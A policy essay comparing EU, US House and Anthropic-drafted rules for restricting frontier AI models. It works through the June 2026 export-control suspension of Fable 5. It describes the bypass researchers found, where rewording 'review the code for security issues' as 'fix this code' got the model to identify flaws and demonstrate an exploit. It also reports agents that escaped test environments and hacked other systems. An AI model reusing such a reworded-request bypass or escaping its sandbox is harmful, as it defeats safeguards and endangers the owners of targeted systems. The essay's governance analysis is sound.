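Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents. If these are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. A scientific panel can alert it to such risks. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

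Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For these heavier measures, the article sets only the general condition that they be necessary and appropriate. The principle of proportionality still applies, but it is odd that the law specifies the evidence needed for the milder measure and not for the severe ones.

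The developer has a right to know the exact grounds for a restriction and normally gets at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases the Commission can act first, but it then has to hear the developer as soon as possible and review the measure promptly. Before imposing a restriction, the Commission may discuss the problem with the developer and make any promises the developer offers legally binding. The Commission both investigates and decides, so the main independent check is an appeal to the EU courts. An appeal does not suspend the measure unless the court orders a suspension.

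Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026, in a story that Reuters relayed, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web (October 2026), in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, noted that some lawyers argue a research exemption excludes such tests from the law.

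The AI Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. The exemption could cover the unreleased model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, but it is a weaker defence for the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. If the Commission opens a case, it will have to explain which models and duties the case covers before the companies can answer properly.

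### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would turn some of the promises in the voluntary White House Accord into legal duties. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in committee.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

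Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the bill because it does not write technical standards into law. Fathom praises the government's power to revoke an evaluator's licence if its work proves inadequate. But each developer would still choose its own evaluator, and a lenient evaluator's failure might be discovered only after someone was hurt.

Under the bill, the Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk using the same figures for deaths, injuries and damage as California's SB 53. The risk has to be foreseeable and material, but the bill does not specify how probable the incident must be. The Secretary could limit an order to certain users or uses, and would have to state what the developer could do to have the order lifted.

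An order would begin as provisional. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. It would have 10 days after receiving the order to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on current facts. If the developer asked for the order to end, the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days.

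At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order and give the developer all the information behind it. The bill makes no exception here for classified information, so a Secretary who relied on intelligence could face a difficult choice. But the Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary picks, would also run the hearing, so the developer would be asking the office that suspended its model to admit a mistake.

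Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except to hear claims that the law itself was unconstitutional. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days, the developer might never get a ruling on whether the order was justified. Fable 5 was off the market for less than half that time. A federal court in Washington would have to review a final order quickly, but could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

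The bill protects developers from improvised restrictions. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only as the bill provides.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* quotes a June essay in which Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Days after the essay, Anthropic received the export-control letter about Fable 5. On 16 October, Politico published Anthropic's draft of a federal law.

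*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft bill that would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and they would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

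Up to this point the draft is similar to the FRONTIER Act, including the figures for deaths and damage. The main difference is that the Commerce Department could not block a model on its own. It would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, sets out the critics' case. Under the draft, the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not also tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The government would certainly raise that harm, since it would be the reason for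 the case, but a law that lists only the harms of blocking could still influence the result.

The evaluators could certify themselves, without meeting any government standard. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin concludes that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model.

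Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, but that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse. He accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He wrote that Anthropic would revise the wording on state laws and was open to discussing the risk threshold. He also said the draft would not replace national security powers or export controls. That statement is hard to reconcile with the reported ban on suspensions by any other agency, unless the ban is narrower than it sounds.

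In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the government has to be able to take a model down before arguing the case, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. He points out that even under workplace safety law, officials can get a temporary court order without notifying the employer.

His example suggests that getting a judge's approval need not be slow. Federal judges can issue emergency orders within hours, usually for up to 14 days, and hold a full hearing before the order expires. The department would need to show only a serious and urgent danger to get the first order, but would have to prove its case to extend it. The draft could adopt this approach and still have an independent judge decide, which is its strongest protection against political abuse.

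| | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Pending in committee | Discussion draft |
| Who can block a model | The Commission | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge |
| Before a block takes effect | Ten working days to respond, unless urgent | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless urgent | The government makes its case in court |
| Court's role | Hears appeals | Overturns only arbitrary or unlawful final orders | Decides every question afresh |
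| Outside evaluators | The Commission can appoint experts | Licensed by the government, hired by the developer | Registered and self-certified; the developer may pay |

### People who are not at the hearing

Most of these procedures are designed around the government and one developer, but the decisions affect many other people, including evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, a lead evaluator would sign each report and certify that it omitted nothing important, but a colleague who disagreed with its conclusion would have no right to add a dissent. Evaluators could be allowed to publish dissents alongside the report, as Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson did with the D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic, with any dangerous details in a confidential annex.

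The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public, including a developer's employees, report safety incidents to the government in confidence. But officials would be required to review only developers' reports and could ignore the rest. The bill also doesn't ban retaliation. California's SB 53 already protects employees responsible for managing serious risks, and requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. Cimino said Anthropic's draft would leave whistleblower laws to the states. The process should also be fair to the developer, so an employee's allegation should normally lead to a test before it leads to a restriction.

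Rep. Obernolte's office says the FRONTIER Act spares smaller innovators by basing its main duties on AI spending. This is true of the audits, but emergency orders could apply to anyone who has trained a frontier model, whatever their revenue. A small company would have the same ten days as Google to request a hearing, and would face the same penalty of up to $10 million a day for disobeying an order.

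Developers who publish their weights cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. If a start-up had built its product on a modified version, its model could fall under the order, but only the original developer could request the hearing. The EU gives companies that build on someone else's model a right to complain to the Commission about breaches of the rules, but this does not help them if the Commission itself makes the mistake.

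Users usually learn of a suspension when the model stops working. If the danger allowed it, a government could let hospitals and other critical users keep temporary access. It could also accept short written statements from users before making an order permanent, though it would have to guard against statements that the developer had organised.

The people a dangerous model might injure are the hardest to represent, because nobody yet knows who they are. While a developer can challenge an order, there is often no one to challenge a decision not to act. The FRONTIER Act gives an evaluator 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophe but sets no deadline for the Secretary to respond. Congress could add a deadline and require the Secretary to send Congress written reasons for any decision not to act.

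## Worked example: the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the United States for the first time used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The controls covered Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and lasted 18 days. Officials imposed them about a day after hearing that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the government and Anthropic never agreed on how serious the finding was.

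| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to a small vetted group |
| 11 June | Amazon tells US officials about a way past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department's letter arrives at 5:21 pm, and both models are offline by about 10 pm |
| 14 June | Anthropic's technical staff reach Washington; security experts release an open letter |
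| 16 June | Talks stall with the controls still in place |
| 18 June | Four members of Congress send the Commerce Department twelve questions |
| 23 June | A customer, Legion LegalTech, sues the government |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was testing Fable 5 in the week of its release. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's researchers found the bypass and promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call on another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. He added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier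 models.

At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. Evidence of more jailbreaks from the other companies might have strengthened the government's case, but officials did not publish any.

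### The government's account and Anthropic's

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's side in a post on 13 June, which Tom's Hardware summarises in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. He said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak of the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks wrote that the administration then acted "reluctantly". He argued that a bypass giving people access to a cyberweapon had to be serious, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as one. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* quotes a senior White House official calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours".

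Sources close to Anthropic gave a different account, saying the company had notified the government several times before the release and heard no objection. They said officials then called at 1 pm on 12 June, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. One of these sources denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue, but a source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic's opening position was to do nothing (Axios' *They screwed us* (2026)).

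The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In both, Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor and kept the models running until the letter came. It later needed about two weeks to produce and test a better classifier, so it could not have delivered that fix in 90 minutes. Because Anthropic would neither withdraw the model nor fix it that day, officials may have thought it was refusing to act. It is still unclear whether Anthropic offered a slower fix, but a record of the calls could show this.

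The press reported a third reason. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) wrote that, according to one person familiar with the matter, officials also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Some weeks earlier, the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications firm, and a source close to the company said it had quickly complied. Mowshowitz, citing The Verge, wrote in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that the report of Chinese access had confused that incident with the new one.

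Even so, the earlier incident may help explain why officials decided so quickly. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the incident damaged officials' trust in Anthropic, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's report may therefore have affected the timing of the controls more than the decision to seek them.

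### What would have proved either side wrong

The government publicly claimed that the bypass exposed a cyberweapon. A testable version of this claim is that a person with a stated level of skill can use this technique with Fable 5 to find and exploit software flaws that the same person could not exploit with any other public model. Anthropic claimed that the demonstration showed nothing special. A testable version is that other public models produce the same results when given the same code and requests.

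Anthropic tested its own claim and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight other models it tried could produce the exploit demonstration. The weakest of them was probably Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that nobody had proposed to restrict.

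If these results are right, the material the researchers obtained added almost nothing to what an attacker already had. But the results do not show how much more the technique could have obtained, since people who want to prove that a safeguard has a hole may stop once they have something to show. Mowshowitz illustrates this objection with a bear that eats only two flowers after leaving its cage, which is still worrying because the bear got out.

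He also proposed a test that would answer the objection. Testers would take real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. One group would attack it using Fable 5 and the reported technique, and another using the two weaker models, with neither group told where the flaw was. The government's claim would fail if the Fable 5 group did no better, while Anthropic's assurance that the technique gave no Mythos-level help would fail if that group did clearly better. Anthropic's post reports no test of this kind.

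### What the Amazon report contained

*The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Katie Moussouris, gives the most detailed description of the report. Moussouris runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. She believed she was the only outside expert to have read the report. Anthropic had given it to her, though she said it was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026).

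The researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, a process that took several steps by hand. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work, since programmers need to find a flaw, repair it and check that the repair holds.

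Fable 5 refused a request in one wording and did much the same work in another. That is a small bypass, so Mowshowitz went too far in concluding from her account that there had been no jailbreak. The exploit demonstration is also harder to dismiss than the repairs. The list of blocked uses that Anthropic published after the model's return includes developing exploits and generating them automatically. A script that checks a repair may have to trigger the original flaw, so a defender's test can also give an attacker a starting point.

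Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour without weakening the model for defenders. She was wrong about whether it could be fixed, at least for the specific technique, because Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks it in over 99 per cent of cases. She was right to expect a drawback, since Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic gave no figure for these false alarms, so readers cannot tell how much the classifier disrupts legitimate work.

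### What outsiders still could not check

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own researchers praised safeguards that the department had judged inadequate. But outsiders have only Anthropic's account, without scores, methods or hours of testing, and "extraordinarily strong" is too vague for any test result to refute.

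They also could not repeat the replication tests, because Anthropic's post does not include the code, the prompts or the number of attempts each model needed. A model that succeeds every time is far more useful to an attacker than one that succeeds once in fifty attempts, yet both can "produce the same demonstration". It also matters whether the weaker models had to find the flaw themselves or received a hint. Some of the code was open source with known flaws, so publishing the prompts used on that code would have revealed little that an attacker did not know.

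The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak, which Anthropic had disclosed at launch, was better public evidence for concern than Amazon's report. A government worried about Fable 5's safeguards could have asked how many harmful tasks that jailbreak unlocked, but officials' public statements focused on the Amazon report.

### How severe was the bypass?

Anthropic outlined its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale on 30 June and published the draft after Fable 5's return, so nobody could have used it on 12 June. Anthropic wrote the scale with partners including Amazon, whose researchers had found the bypass. The scale is still useful for identifying the point of disagreement.

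The scores below are illustrative and assume that every axis runs from 0 to 4.

| Axis | If other models can do the same | If the technique helps attackers slightly | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 1 | Eight other models matched the demonstration, but the technique's limit is unknown |
| Breadth | Not scored | 2 | It worked on several pieces of code, but for a narrow kind of task |
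| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | 1 | The researchers needed several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Not scored | 4 | Any programmer might type "fix this code" |
| Result | CJS-0 | 8 points out of 16 | |

Scoring stops if the capability gain is zero, so raising that score from zero to one would raise the bypass's total from zero to half the available points. Anthropic's replication tests support a score of zero. But an assessor who thought the technique could do slightly more than the researchers had shown would reach a very different total from the same facts, which is another reason for the test Mowshowitz proposed.

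*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a 26 June proposal from the think tank CNAS, would rate a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it unlocks, whether it works in long automated tasks, how dangerous the unlocked material is and how many people could obtain it. The Amazon technique would rate high only on the last criterion. CNAS lists responses ranging from patching the jailbreak to cutting off public access, and the appropriate response to the Amazon technique would be near the patching end.

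### Narrower measures

The simplest way to narrow the order would have been to exempt Mythos 5. Its vetted users already had the model without some of Fable 5's safeguards, so a way around those safeguards gave them little new. Suspected Chinese access would be a better reason to restrict Mythos 5, but the fitting response would be to remove the suspected user, as the government and Anthropic had apparently done weeks earlier without export controls. On 26 June officials approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations while Fable 5 stayed offline, an arrangement they could have started with.

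Anthropic could have sent all requests to review or repair code to Opus 4.8, Fable 5's usual fallback, until it had a better classifier. Programmers would have lost a lot, but teachers and translators could have kept using Fable 5. Anthropic could also have monitored use more closely, because it required customers to let it keep Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Officials might reasonably have doubted that monitoring would catch an attack in time.

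The order was also poorly matched to the danger. It restricted people by nationality, so if Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the model while a Canadian hospital lost access. Anthropic could not do this, so the order affected every user. That seems to have been the intention. According to a Wall Street Journal account that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the controls meant the model could not remain available, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If so, a direct order to suspend Fable 5 would at least have made the aim explicit.

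Officials also had to explain why GPT-5.5 and other models stayed on sale. One told Axios that no other model passed the bar Mythos had set. That justifies the different treatment only if the bypass gave people Mythos-level abilities, rather than just what GPT-5.5 already offered.

### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most of these people lost only what Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8. Comparing Fable 5 with existing tools therefore lowers the estimate of both the danger of the bypass and the harm of the suspension.

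Cyber-defenders probably lost more from the suspension of Mythos 5 than from that of Fable 5, which already blocked much of their work. Partners had been using the Mythos models to find flaws in important software before attackers did. More than 100 security leaders and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, SC Media reported. They included Alex Stamos, formerly head of security at Facebook. The letter argued that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*.

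The signatories knew well what defenders need, so the letter is strong evidence of the suspension's harm to defenders. It is weaker evidence about the risk because, as Moussouris noted, colleagues who shared her view had not yet read the Amazon report. AI Village, which helped draft the letter, accepts in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that countries have a right to regulate their companies, and asks for a more grounded and transparent process.

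The order also hurt safety testing. The UK AI Security Institute lost access to the models while evaluating them. Britain asked for an exemption for its citizens and companies, but Mowshowitz quotes a New York Post report in which an official called any such exemption "completely illogical". Removing skilled testers seems unlikely to help officials learn whether the safeguards worked.

Some of the damage may outlast the controls. Lawfare describes a loss of trust among users worldwide, and reports that a leading Japanese AI laboratory advertised its new model as free from "the risk of export controls". Customers who switch to a foreign model, or to one whose weights they can download, also escape the next American restriction.

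### The case for acting at once

Anthropic had itself judged a Mythos-class model too dangerous for general release without safeguards. When a large, technically competent company that had invested billions in Anthropic reported a way to bypass those safeguards, officials had a serious reason to worry. They could not know that afternoon whether the researchers had found a minor weakness or part of a major one. Taking the model offline for a weekend was also reversible, unlike an attack on a bank or a power station.

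This argument does not depend on the bypass being serious. Mowshowitz thought the government's technical claim was nonsense, but he believed Anthropic should have taken the model offline while it argued. Moussouris's account does not refute the argument either, because officials had to decide before they could read her assessment.

But an argument from uncertainty becomes weaker as the uncertainty shrinks. Anthropic said on the evening of 12 June that it had confirmed that other models, including GPT-5.5, could match the demonstration, and government testers could have checked that over the weekend. The argument supports a pause of a few days, and perhaps a longer one if the early tests had gone badly. It does not explain why the controls were still in force more than two weeks later, unless officials had evidence they never showed.

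### What the letter told Anthropic

The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before making either model available to any foreign person anywhere, "until further notice", and warned of civil and criminal penalties. It gave no specific details of the national security concern, according to Anthropic, which had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company could comply, but it had few specific claims to respond to.

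The four members of Congress, two Democrats and two Republicans, asked for most of what the letter lacked. In their own letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they requested the technical evaluations behind the decision. They also asked whether other models had the same ability, when officials first raised their concern, what would get the controls lifted and who would decide. They asked for answers by 26 June. One of the signatories, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act the next month.

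Even by the administration's account, in which officials pleaded with Anthropic for hours, the company had less than a day to respond to the request for a fix. That can be enough notice for an emergency pause, but it is far too little for a restriction with no end date. The government offered no formal hearing afterwards, and the company negotiated with the same administration that had imposed the controls.

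The rules had also changed without warning. Ten days earlier the White House had chosen voluntary reviews of new models and disclaimed mandatory licensing, as Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out. The Cato Institute objected that nobody could have followed a rule they didn't know existed, and that similar cases should be treated the same way.

Sacks denied that the administration's earlier disputes with Anthropic played any part. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that denial harder to believe by publicly celebrating the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Hegseth did not sign the letter, and his satisfaction does not prove Lutnick's motive. But a developer already in court with the administration has good reason to want someone else to decide on such controls.

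### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular export and requires no prior public consultation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One is limited to military-intelligence uses by people or bodies from certain listed countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered nearly all foreigners and did not identify any such use. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

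Both provisions apply only if Anthropic was exporting something. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But users of Fable 5 see only its answers, not its weights or source code. According to the essay, the responsible bureau said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

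The government could reply that a foreign laboratory might copy some of the model's abilities by training its own model on the answers. The essay points out that engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule exempts that version. If the chance of a laborious reconstruction doesn't make that version a release, the chance of copying a model through its answers probably doesn't make the answers a release either.

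Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government. He found its legal framework at least plausible on its face, and distinguished three things it might control:

- **The weights** fit the law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when people use the model. Controlling them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, including some who might be needed to fix the safeguards.
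- **Dangerous answers** might count as technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks.
- **All access to the model** is the hardest to justify. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it.

Rozenshtein thought the government could defend a ban on all access only as a way to prevent dangerous answers, and only if Anthropic's filters were inadequate. A judge would then have had to decide whether the filters were adequate, the same factual question the engineers were arguing about.

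Anthropic did not challenge the order in court. Mowshowitz guessed that it would probably have won if a court had reached the merits, but that suing would have ended most hopes of a settlement. A customer sued instead. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had Canadian developers in Canada who lost access to Fable 5. The company asked the federal court in Washington to set the order aside. In its complaint, it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported.

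Legion argued that the order went beyond the export-control and emergency-powers statutes (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026)) and that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud (TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*). Legion dropped the case after the models became available again. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of its lawyers said that companies building on American AI still faced the same threat of arbitrary disruption. The controls ended before a court ruled on the dispute, so a future administration could rely on the same legal theory.

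### What a fair process could have done in 18 days

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States had no standard way to evaluate such a risk and no proportionate remedies once it found one. But most of the people needed for a better process were available. Amazon had the prompts, Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by 14 June, and CAISI was able to test the safeguards before the end of the month. However, Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reports that officials had told CAISI to stop similar work while they implemented the executive order Trump signed in early June.

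Here is one timetable they could have followed:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Officials give Anthropic the Amazon report and name the behaviour they fear. They order a pause of up to three days for Fable 5 only. Vetted partners keep Mythos 5. |
| 13–15 June | CAISI reruns the prompts on Fable 5 and several rival models, with Amazon and Anthropic watching. |
| 15 June | If the rivals match Fable 5, it returns with code review and repair sent to Opus 4.8. If not, officials extend the pause for a week and give reasons. |
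| 16–19 June | Testers attack real, unpatched software in a sealed environment, using Fable 5 with the technique or a weaker model. |
| 20–22 June | Anthropic answers the results before an official who took no part in the earlier calls. Defenders and other customers send short written statements. |
| 23 June | The official publishes a decision, with dangerous details removed, and Anthropic can appeal to a court. |
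| 30 June | Any remaining restriction expires unless officials repeat the tests and find that the risk persists. |

Four days is a short time for the second test, so its result would be uncertain. Choosing the software in advance would help, since Anthropic already had a stock of unpatched flaws that Mythos had found. The software's owners would need to consent, and everyone involved would have to keep the flaws secret until the owners had fixed them.

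CNAS recommends a permanent version of the early steps, in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and try them on models across the industry. Anthropic has promised to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock and to let the government test its safeguards earlier. Under these arrangements, Amazon's researchers could have sent their report to people able to reproduce its results, and the government need not have learned of it through a conversation between a chief executive and the Treasury Secretary.

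On Anthropic's evidence, Fable 5 would have returned by 15 June with one group of requests restricted, and Mythos 5 would never have gone offline. If the tests had instead shown that the technique unlocked Mythos-level hacking, by 23 June officials would have had a finding they could defend in court and a good reason to keep Fable 5 off the market until Anthropic fixed it.
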